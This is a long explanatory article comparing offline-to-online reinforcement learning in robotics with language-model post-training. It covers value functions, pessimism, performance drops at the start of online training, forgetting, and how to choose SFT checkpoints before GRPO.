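# What offline-to-online reinforcement learning in robotics teaches about post-training language models

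## Learning from recorded data, then from experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns how to act from rewards. In its textbook form, the program starts with no knowledge and improves by trial and error. Offline-to-online reinforcement learning has two stages. During offline training, the program learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without trying anything new. During online training, it learns from behaviour that its current version produces. Robotics researchers have worked on this approach since about 2020, because training a robot from scratch by trial and error is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, while recordings of earlier robots or human operators often already exist.

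Developers of large language models proceed in a similar order. They first train a model on example responses, or on pairs of responses that someone has already ranked, and then on responses that the model itself writes. In robotics, performance often drops when online training begins, and roboticists have proposed many fixes. Whether language-model developers can use any of these fixes depends on how similar the two settings are, and judging that requires some shared vocabulary.

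### States, actions and values

At each step, an agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward* and arrives in a new state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, which in modern work is a neural network, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

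The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay, which encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ at 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

A *value function* estimates expected return. V(s) estimates the return from following the policy from state s, and the *Q-function*, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. The network that learns a value function is called the *critic*.

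An agent could learn values by waiting until each attempt ends and recording the return. Most robot-control methods use a shortcut called the Bellman backup, which replaces the old estimate after every single step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The right-hand side contains a value estimate, so the critic trains towards a target that is partly its own output, which is called *bootstrapping*.

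A small example from Murphy's overview shows how the backup works. Five cells stand in a column. An attempt ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell, and only the bottom cell gives a reward, which is 1. From the three cells in between, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can move up or down. With γ at 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the first round of backups gives "down from cell 3" a value of 1. The second round gives "down from cell 2" a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third gives "down from cell 1" a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reward affects the values one cell further back each round, and the agent never needs to see a complete successful run from the top. It can combine the beginning of one recorded attempt with the end of another, which researchers call stitching.

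### Why untried actions look too good

The same mechanism also carries errors backwards. Suppose the agent learns the column of cells from a recording that includes every move except "up from cell 2". The critic still assigns that move a value, because a neural network gives an output for any input. Say it assigns 1.5, although the true value is about 0.73 and no behaviour in this world can earn more than 1. The backup takes the maximum over moves, so it uses 1.5 as the value of cell 2. "Up from cell 3" then becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which exceeds the correct value of 1 for "down from cell 3". An agent that follows these values moves away from the reward when it is one step short of it, then goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

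The recording in this example contains every move a good policy would make, so its *coverage* of good behaviour is complete. The result is still useless because of a single *out-of-distribution action*, one that the data does not contain in that situation.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called this problem extrapolation error and noted that the estimate for an action can be arbitrarily bad when there is no data near it. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) traced the instability of existing methods largely to bootstrapping from such actions, which causes error to accumulate from one backup to the next.

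*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why a critic's errors don't cancel out, even when its estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Taking the maximum favors actions whose values are overestimated. If two actions are both worth exactly 1, and the critic's estimate for each is off by 0.2, up or down with equal chance, each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is 1.2 three times out of four and 0.8 otherwise, so it averages 1.1. With ten such actions, the largest estimate is nearly always 1.2, because at least one is almost certain to be too high.

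Online training naturally corrects overestimates. An agent that overrates "up from cell 2" will try it, get less than it expected, and lower the estimate. An offline agent can't try the move, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that the lack of this self-correction can have catastrophic results.

Designers of offline methods have addressed this in roughly two ways. Some methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so that the critic rarely has to rate actions unlike those in the data. This constraint can be too strict. In Murphy's example, the dataset consists of uniformly random actions, and a policy that must resemble it will be nearly random too, even where the best action is clear from the data. Some methods therefore require only that the policy choose actions that appear in the data, in any proportion.

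Other methods don't constrain the policy directly. They train the critic to give low values to actions that the data barely covers, an approach called *pessimism*, or conservatism. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which pushes down the values of actions outside the data. A later variant, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), sets a lower limit on those values.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces a method, IQL, that trains the critic without evaluating actions missing from the data. IQL learns the value of a state from the recorded actions alone, using a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. When the loss weights both errors equally, the learned value is the average value of the recorded actions. As the relative weight on underestimates grows, the learned value approaches that of the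 best recorded action, which is the maximum in the Bellman backup restricted to actions in the data.

Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, avoids these difficulties because it copies the recorded actions and needs no critic. However, it copies good and bad recordings alike. Offline reinforcement learning involves the difficulties of estimating values, but it may perform better than the behaviour in the data.

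### The two-stage recipe in robotics

*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that existing algorithms had trouble continuing to learn online after offline training. The researchers gave several of them 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and then trained them online. Methods that learned from complete observed returns or only from fresh data were about ten times slower than methods that bootstrapped. A standard bootstrapping algorithm hardly benefited from the recordings, and even when its policy was pre-trained by imitation, performance dipped at the start of online training. An offline method that held the policy close to the data began well but then improved very slowly, and loosening its constraint brought back the initial dip.

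Their own algorithm, advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), keeps a bootstrapping critic but updates the policy by imitation, giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage. It learned skills such as opening a drawer on real robots. IQL followed in 2021 with the same kind of policy update and a safer critic, and Kostrikov and colleagues presented online fine-tuning as one of its strengths. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) introduced a method for *replay*, which means mixing old recordings into the batches for online training. The method trains an extra network to estimate how closely each recording resembles what the agent does now, so that relevant recordings come up more often. It also uses several critics together. Even so, Murphy wrote at the end of 2025 that most offline algorithms still lose performance when they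 go online.

A loss of performance can be temporary or lasting. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) use *unlearning* for a drop at the start of online training from which the agent recovers, after using part of that training to regain ability it already had. *Forgetting* is a loss of pretrained ability that further online training does not restore in practice. In language-model work, the word usually refers to earlier tasks. If a model gets worse at translation while training on mathematics, more of the same training is unlikely to restore that ability, because the mathematics problems don't reward translation. Unlearning and forgetting look identical on a graph until the run has continued long enough, so a drop reported from a short run could be either. They also require different measurements, because unlearning shows up on the task being trained, while forgetting often shows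 up only on other tasks.

Most of the robotics evidence comes from simulated tasks in *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for offline learning. Three groups of tasks recur, and *AdamO* (2026) still lists all three among the standard tests. The descriptions here follow *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024).

- AntMaze asks a four-legged robot with eight controllable joints to walk through a maze to a goal, with a reward only on arrival and recordings that the agent has to stitch together.
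- FrankaKitchen asks a robot arm to carry out four jobs in sequence in a simulated kitchen.
- Adroit asks a five-fingered hand with 28 degrees of freedom to turn a pen, open a door or move a ball, with a reward only for success and a narrow dataset built from 25 human demonstrations and an imitator's attempts.

### How developers post-train a language model

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. All training after that is post-training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training in the terms above by treating a response as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. The probability of a whole response is the product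 of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, it produces that response one time in five.

In a coarser description, the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and the attempt then ends. Lambert prefers this description for training on human preferences, because the reward normally comes once, for the whole response, and developers usually do not discount later rewards. Both descriptions fit the same training run, but the token-level one matters when a critic has to score an unfinished response.

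Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or, increasingly, by other models. Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning.

Developers next need a way to judge responses. For qualities that are hard to define, such as tone and helpfulness, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and train a *reward model* to score any response. For mathematics and programming, they often don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. Training on these automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

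*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of better responses relative to worse ones. DPO is usually offline, because the pairs exist before training starts. Online DPO applies the same update to new pairs. The current model generates several responses, a reward model or another judge selects the better and the worse, and the cycle repeats after the update.

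*PPO* (proximal policy optimization) and *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) are online from the outset. Both sample responses from the model, score them, and make the tokens of good responses more likely. They differ in how they judge whether a response is good. PPO trains a critic, which language-model researchers call a value model, to predict the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far, and judges a response by how far its score exceeds the prediction. GRPO has no critic and instead compares a group of responses to the same prompt with each other. If two out of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before rescaling by the spread of the group's scores. If all eight are correct, every score equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

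Developers commonly add a penalty for differences between the current model and the one that entered the online stage. They measure these differences with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. This *KL anchoring* keeps the model from drifting too far as training increases its reward.

Post-training recipes have grown longer, and Lambert describes how their stages fit together. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used SFT on about 10,000 examples, built a reward model from 33,000 prompts, and ran PPO on 31,000 more. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then online training with verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 relied more on online training. Its developers began with a relatively small SFT stage of over 100,000 reasoning samples and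 ran reinforcement learning until it stopped helping. They then used the resulting model to produce about 800,000 examples for another round of SFT, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

Several 2026 recipes add multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers train specialists, each with its own SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then train one final model on its own responses with the specialists as teachers. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Practice still varies widely between laboratories.

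So a language model may move from offline to online training more than once, while the robot in a typical experiment does so only once. It can also be hard to tell which kind of training a stage is. Tülu 3's preference data counts as "on-policy" because the model being trained had written responses for it, but the pairs were complete before preference training began, so that stage is offline in the sense used for robots. Zhao and colleagues warn against equating the on-policy/off-policy distinction, which concerns who produced the data, with the online/offline distinction, which concerns whether new data keeps arriving.

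The table compares the two settings for the ordinary case of one prompt and one response. Training with tools or over several turns shares some features with robotics, such as an environment whose responses the model cannot predict.

| Element | Robot control | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of joints and objects | Prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | A continuous setting for every joint at once | One token from a finite vocabulary, or the whole response |
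| Effect of an action | Physics, which the agent has to discover | The token joins the text. NO COUNTERPART to unknown physics |
| Reward | Signal from the task, often only on success | Score from a reward model or an automatic check, usually once per response |
| Reward model learned from human preferences | NO COUNTERPART in AntMaze, FrankaKitchen or Adroit | Common where no automatic check exists |
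| Offline data | Recorded steps with their rewards, of mixed quality | Example responses for SFT, ranked pairs for DPO |
| Critic at the end of offline training | A Q-function, which the online stage inherits | NO COUNTERPART: SFT and DPO leave no separate critic |
| Critic during online training | The same Q-function, still bootstrapping | A value model in PPO. NO COUNTERPART in GRPO |
| Pessimism about untried actions | Low values, as in CQL | NO COUNTERPART in SFT or standard DPO |
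| Staying close to earlier behaviour | Constraint towards the recorded actions | KL penalty towards the starting model |
| Cost of a trial | Robot time, wear, risk of damage; computing time in simulation | Computing time to write and score a response. NO COUNTERPART to wear or damage |
| Second attempt from the same state | Someone or something has to reset the scene | The developer submits the same text again |

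## Choosing the offline checkpoint to start from

Offline training usually produces several *checkpoints* (saved copies of the network), because developers vary the algorithm, the data or the length of training. They then have to pick one to train online. A checkpoint's score before online training only weakly predicts how well it will do afterward, so the highest-scoring checkpoint may not be the best one to start from.

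### Robot scores before and after online training

Nakamoto and colleagues report that methods that perform better offline tend to do worse in online training, even on the same task. They cite two earlier papers, whose numbers only partly support this.

One is the IQL paper by Kostrikov and colleagues, who trained three methods offline on nine AntMaze and Adroit tasks and then trained each online for a million steps. The order of the total scores didn't change: IQL went from 408 to 598, CQL from 183 to 241, and AWAC from 154 to 211. But the order did change on some individual tasks. In one small maze, CQL rose from 31 to 99 while IQL rose only from 75 to 84. On the Adroit task of moving a ball, all three methods started within a point of zero. IQL started lowest but finished at 31, while the other two stayed below 3.

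The other source, *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports online training for four methods on 16 combinations of simulated robot and dataset. On one dataset for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, IQL fell from 96 to 44 during online training, while AWAC rose from 51 to 84. Xiao and colleagues call the cause of IQL's fall unclear. Their own method started highest on that dataset, at 109, and finished highest, at 112. The method that led before online training still led afterwards in nine of the 16 combinations. In five of the other seven, its initial lead had been less than a point. So a high offline score doesn't in itself make a method do worse online, but it doesn't protect against a collapse either.

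A method's intended purpose is no more reliable as a guide. Nair and colleagues designed AWAC for online fine-tuning, and it made some of the largest gains in Xiao's experiments. But in *CORL* (2022), a library that re-implements offline methods, AWAC ranked last of six methods after online training and improved only in the simplest maze.

In Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments, five methods had similar average scores after offline training, between 42 and 50, but ranged from 29 to 90 after online training. Two of the five used CQL offline and started online training at 42. The one that kept CQL's pessimism online reached 71, and the one that switched to a standard online algorithm fell to 29. No test of the checkpoint could have predicted that difference, because it came from the online algorithm. In all the comparisons above, each method also trains online in its own way, so the results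 don't isolate the checkpoint's effect.

### When the starting score is itself a guess

The starting scores above come from running each policy in a simulator. Trials on a physical robot are expensive, so developers often rank candidate policies by *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's return from the recorded data alone.

*Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. For each of 16 datasets from simulated legged robots, the researchers trained 16 candidates (four algorithms with four settings each). They compared ways to spend a fixed number of online steps, scoring the results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best result any candidate could have reached with perfect foresight.

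| Use of the online steps | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: keep the candidate with the best estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Train the candidate with the best estimate | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Try out all 16 and keep the best, untrained | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Switch between candidates as results come in | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Training the wrong candidate usually scored far lower than picking the best one and not training it further. One exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot, with data from a random policy. Every candidate was poor, so picking the best scored only 4, while further training scored 58.

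The adaptive method in the last row trains one candidate for 10,000 steps, tests it for another 10,000 and forecasts its future scores. It switches to another candidate when the upper end of that forecast drops below the other candidate's. Bozkurt and colleagues also found that changing only the random seed could significantly change both the offline result and how online training went, so one good run is weak evidence that a recipe works.

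Language-model developers mostly don't have to guess how well a checkpoint performs, because they can run it on a benchmark before training it further. They still need to know whether an accurate score predicts the result of online training. Researchers can test this more cleanly with language models than in the robot comparisons, because they can put every checkpoint through the same online stage.

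### High SFT scores that mislead

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO. They varied the number of worked mathematics solutions in the SFT data, the number of passes over them, and whether the solutions were short, long or randomly chosen. They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

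Repetition accounts for part of the gap. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving for up to four passes over the same SFT data, but its score after GRPO stopped improving after two. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score considerably, yet the model scored lower after GRPO than it did without SFT. Training on short solutions raised the SFT score fastest but made the model significantly worse after GRPO. Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after GRPO.

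Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the *held-out loss*, which measures how improbable the model finds example solutions that it did not train on. It eventually rises as SFT repeats the same data, even while benchmark scores improve. The other is *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. From n sampled responses, c of them correct, the estimate is:

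Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct response.

An invented example shows why Pass@k matters for online training. Checkpoints A and B both have a Pass@1 of 25%. A always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while B has a 25% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Pass@64 is therefore 25% for A and almost 100% for B. GRPO can't learn anything from A, because all of A's responses to a given problem get the same score. With eight responses per problem, B produces a mix of right and wrong answers about 90% of the time, which GRPO can learn from.

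The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the result after GRPO. A value of 1 means the predictor ranked the checkpoints in exactly the right order.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
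| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Pass@64 is clearly a better guide for choosing a checkpoint than the SFT score, though the SFT score is still quite useful. Held-out loss works only for comparing checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, because a model trained on short solutions will assign low probability to long ones however well it reasons.

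Pass@k has sometimes failed in another setting. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the SFT loss and then ran identical GRPO on logic puzzles. The ranking of the 19 models changed considerably after GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the checkpoint with the best SFT score was trained with a loss that skips every token to which the model assigns low probability, and it finished last after GRPO, below ordinary SFT. Pass@k with a large k did not always predict the final ranking either. Kang and colleagues varied data and training duration, so Pass@64 may be more reliable for those choices than for comparing training objectives, but neither group tested this explanation.

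### When to stop SFT

A checkpoint can also lose abilities that its developer isn't measuring. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in the training version, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar version.

Accuracy on the unfamiliar version peaked at around checkpoint 140 and then declined. Loss and accuracy on the training version kept improving, so neither showed the decline. Jin and colleagues then ran PPO from checkpoints between 0 and 1,600. PPO restored the lost ability only from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training version, and it generally did not beat the early peak. They argue that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures, so it learns too little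 from a model that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

They found a similar pattern in a more realistic pipeline, with SFT on general reasoning examples followed by online training on mathematics:

| Model | Measure | Early peak | End of SFT | After online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other benchmarks | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
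| Qwen2.5-3B | Other benchmarks | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

All the training after the early peak improved the larger model's performance in mathematics by about three points and reduced it elsewhere by less than one. The smaller model improved by about two points in mathematics and lost nearly three elsewhere.

These results suggest stopping SFT while the model still fails a sizable share of the problems planned for online training. The range of 40% to 80% comes from one model on one game, so it is only a starting point for a search. Developers who care about unfamiliar tasks should also save early checkpoints and test them on such tasks, since the best one may come long before the loss stops falling.

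Recipes such as Tülu 3 run DPO between SFT and online training, so a developer could start online training from either the SFT or the DPO checkpoint. The experiments here don't show which is better, because all three groups went straight from SFT to online training. A developer could measure Pass@64 on both checkpoints, since it needs only sampled responses, but Kang and colleagues left DPO to future work and did not test whether Pass@64 would rank the two correctly.

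### Candidate causes

The evidence that too much repetition in SFT can hurt is strong, because Kang and colleagues varied the number of passes directly and saw the results change. The reason is less certain. A common explanation is that the model's responses become too similar, which leaves online training little variety to select from. The success of Pass@64 as a predictor fits this explanation, but Pass@64 also rises when a model becomes more capable, and the experiments did not vary the diversity of responses in isolation.

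Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the responses in the SFT data, which another model often wrote, and the responses the trained model will produce online. Suppose the data contains the tokens A, B, C in sequence. The model that wrote them continues from A to B and C with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but the model in training does so with probability 0.02. It will rarely write B and C after A online, so learning to write A to reach them is of little use.

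Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token by the ratio of these probabilities for the rest of the response. Here the weight on A would be 0.02 / 0.72, or about 0.03. In practice PEAR caps each token's effect, so it takes dozens of improbable tokens to bring a weight this low.

PEAR sometimes scored no better than ordinary SFT before GRPO, but it did better afterwards. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B, and from 14% to 39% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on another model's outputs. Weighting each token only by its own probability ratio lowered the result for three of four Qwen3 models. Because Zhang and colleagues changed the weights and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed, their results are stronger evidence for their explanation than a correlation would be. The results do not show that mismatch caused the losses Kang and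 colleagues saw from repetition.

In robotics, the critic may be another reason that offline scores predict online results imperfectly. Nakamoto and colleagues observed that CQL's value estimates jumped in scale at the start of online training, while performance fell and then recovered. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, argue that inherited value estimates stop fitting as the policy and its data change. They keep only the pretrained policy and give it a new critic, which they warm up briefly before fine-tuning. An inherited critic can't explain the language-model results, since SFT doesn't produce a critic and GRPO doesn't use one. Offline scores would therefore probably remain imperfect predictors even if roboticists solved the critic problem.

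### What to measure before committing compute

For a robot, the first choice is to try out the candidate policies, if that is practical. It also helps to compare each policy's return with the average return in its dataset, since *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the policy does not always do better. When trials are not practical, the critic can provide a rough check. A successful demonstration gets closer to the reward at every step, so a good critic's value estimates should rise along the way. *Pre-Training for Robots* (2022) used this trend on held-out demonstrations to choose checkpoints. On a door-opening task, a checkpoint with rising values succeeded, while an over-trained one with nearly flat values failed. The method requires good demonstrations, so it does not suit data of mixed quality.

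For a language model, a developer can do most of the work before any online training:

1. Sample many responses to each of a set of problems like those planned for the online stage. Kang and colleagues used 256 per problem to estimate Pass@64. The same samples show how many problems the model always solves or never solves, which are the ones that teach GRPO nothing.
2. Among checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, discard any that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.
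3. Rank the rest by Pass@64, and test the leaders on tasks outside the training data.
4. If the final score matters as well as the order, run online training from a few checkpoints and fit a line from Pass@64 to the results.

Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute for long responses, but a single GRPO run in Kang's experiments took up to five days. Short trial runs are a risky substitute, because the model that improves fastest at first may not perform best at the end. When the candidates differ in their SFT loss, Zhang's results provide no reliable predictor, so the safest test is to run the full online stage on a smaller model.

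## Why performance falls when online training begins

Nakamoto and colleagues studied the fall in performance on a robot arm that works from camera images. The arm has to place one object in a bin and leave a second, distracting object alone. It has 40 steps per attempt and is rewarded only for success. They trained four methods offline: CQL, IQL, AWAC and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to a standard online algorithm. All four reached a score of around 0.5 out of 1.

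Online training then lasted 100,000 steps. IQL, AWAC and TD3+BC improved slowly. CQL first got worse and needed a large amount of online experience to return to its starting score. It then kept improving and finished at 0.97, compared with 0.81 for IQL and 0.73 for AWAC.

The jump in CQL's value estimates is a clue to why performance fell. After offline training, the estimates were far below the returns the robot actually earned, and performance recovered while the estimates rose to the true range.

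### A correct update that favours the wrong action

A policy that picks the highest-valued action depends on the order of the values, so it can work well even if all of them are much too low. Online training can break that order by correcting some values before others.

Suppose that in some state the recorded action returns 0.8, but a pessimistic critic estimates its return at 0.1. Another action, which isn't in the data, returns 0.3, and the critic estimates its return at 0.05. The policy correctly favours the recorded action. During online training, the agent occasionally tries the other action and receives 0.3, and the critic raises its estimate for that action to 0.3. (In practice this takes several updates, because each one moves the estimate only part of the way.) The policy then switches to the worse action, because 0.3 is higher than the critic's estimate of 0.1 for the recorded action.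 If the agent chose the recorded action nine times in ten before the switch and one time in ten after it, its average return drops from 0.75 to 0.35.

The update was correct and made the critic more accurate, but the agent now rarely takes the recorded action. Performance recovers once the agent has taken that action often enough for the critic to learn that it returns 0.8. With only two actions, the critic might well have corrected its value for the recorded action first. But a robot arm has a continuous range of actions, and the policy goes wrong if any one of them looks better than the recorded action for a while. Cal-QL's floor under the values is meant to prevent this.

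The timing of CQL's recovery fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Nakamoto and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the offline data in a medium-sized AntMaze. With the standard, diverse recordings, CQL's values were already on about the right scale and performance didn't fall. When the recordings instead came from a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal, CQL's values were much too low. Performance dropped as online training corrected them, and never recovered. However, narrow data also makes more of the online states unfamiliar, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the values' scale.

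### The downward spiral

In those experiments, the agent kept training on the recordings alongside its new experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues removed the recordings when online training began. On a FrankaKitchen dataset where only some recordings show the whole job, IQL and CQL fell to a success rate of nearly 0% and never recovered. Cal-QL fell, recovered, and then struggled to get past its starting score. All three worked as intended when the researchers kept the recordings.

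To find the cause of the drop, researchers ran Cal-QL with 0, 5, 10 and 25% old data in each training batch. They tracked the critic's *temporal-difference error*, the gap between a value estimate and its bootstrapped target. The less old data the batches contained, the more the error on that data grew and the further its value estimates diverged. On the new data, the error stayed small in all four runs, so a developer who tracked only that error would have missed the problem.

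An invented example shows how the error can be small while the values are wrong. The discount factor is 0.9, and there is no reward until later. The agent takes a familiar action worth 0.81, which the critic estimates correctly. This leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is worth 0.9 but the pessimistic critic estimates 0.1. The target for the familiar action is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so training pulls its estimate down from 0.81 to 0.09. The estimate for the action before that then drops from 0.73 to 0.08. Every estimate now matches its target, so the error is close to zero, but the values are all too low by a factor of nine.

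If the online algorithm is also pessimistic, it keeps lowering the values of actions missing from its small set of new data, and these lower values enter the next targets. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". The values eventually rose again, but by then the policy had lost what it learned offline. Cal-QL's floor weakened the spiral but didn't prevent it.

Other groups have found similar patterns. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) trained CQL online on four tasks, with and without the offline data, and removing the data often caused performance to drop sharply early in training. The main exception was Adroit's door task, where the policy was poor to begin with, so its performance had little room to fall. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also traces failures to growing error on the offline data and diverging values.

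This explanation fits IQL less well. Zhou and colleagues describe IQL's values as not conservative at all, yet they saw those values spiral downwards too. Unfamiliar states may be enough to start the spiral without deliberate pessimism, but the example above doesn't show how.

The critic's need for time to adjust can't fully explain the drop either. Zhou and colleagues froze the policy for the first 10,000 or 30,000 online steps while the critic trained, but performance still dipped once the policy started training. They had expected this, because the policy also has to adapt to unfamiliar states and to the changed critic.

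### When the values are too high

Overestimates can also ruin a good policy. Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Hopper, the one-legged robot. They trained agents offline on recordings from a moderately skilled policy, then froze the critic and trained only the policy, using recordings from a random policy to stand in for unfamiliar states.

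Performance dropped with all three offline methods Yu and Zhang tried: CQL, AWAC, and a standard online algorithm with an added imitation term. Because the critic never changed, neither a corrected value nor a downward spiral can explain the drop. They attribute it to values that are too high for actions the offline data doesn't cover. The drop was worst for AWAC, and they suggest that pessimism may reduce the problem. Recordings from a random policy are probably much less familiar than the first states a trained policy reaches online, so the experiment shows that inherited values can lower performance, but not how much they usually lower it.

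Nakamoto and colleagues found that IQL normally improved slowly on the pick-and-place task, without a dip. When they made its policy updates more aggressive, it often unlearned as CQL had. They attribute this to the policy selecting unfamiliar actions whose values were overestimated. IQL was therefore stable partly because it was slow.

### Skills that decay before the agent needs them

All the explanations so far involve a critic left over from offline training. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe a cause that doesn't require one. They divide a task into states near the start and states the agent reaches only after succeeding in the early ones. At first, nearly all online data comes from near the start. A neural network uses many of the same weights in every state, so training on early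 states also changes its behaviour in later ones. No data from later states corrects these changes.

In one robot experiment, an agent had to do four jobs in sequence: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, remove a bolt from a wall, and push an object around a wall. The researchers pretrained the agent on the last two jobs until it always succeeded, then trained it on the whole sequence. It lost those two skills while learning the first two jobs, and relearned them slowly. Overall, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch. When the researchers added a loss that kept the policy close to its pretrained behaviour on states from the last two jobs, the agent completed all four jobs 80% of the time. Because the loss preserved only existing skills, this is strong evidence that forgetting had held the agent back.

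Performance can also decay when the starting policy is decent everywhere. Wołczyk and colleagues studied this in NetHack, a dungeon game with a new layout each time. They started with a network trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate a rule-based program. It scored about 5,200 but rarely got past the first level, so online training gave it little experience of deeper ones. After online training with a version of PPO, it scored 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch.

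This network had no critic after imitation training, so the researchers trained one for 500 million steps before fine-tuning, with the rest of the network frozen. The network had inherited no pessimism from offline training, so that can't explain the collapse. This experiment is the closest in this section to language-model training, where developers often follow imitation with PPO and a value model.

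A toy problem removes the critic altogether. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It sees only a signal o, which equals −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its policy has two learned numbers, w and b:

P(right) = σ(w · o + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The agent trains with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action using observed rewards and needs no critic.

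If c = 0.5 and pretraining on the return trip alone produces w = −1 and b = −2, the agent correctly goes left 92% of the time on the way back, but goes right only 18% of the time on the way out. Training it on the way out until it goes right 92% of the time there moves w to −2.6 and b to 1.2. The agent then goes left only 52% of the time on the way back, even though this training used no data from the return trip.

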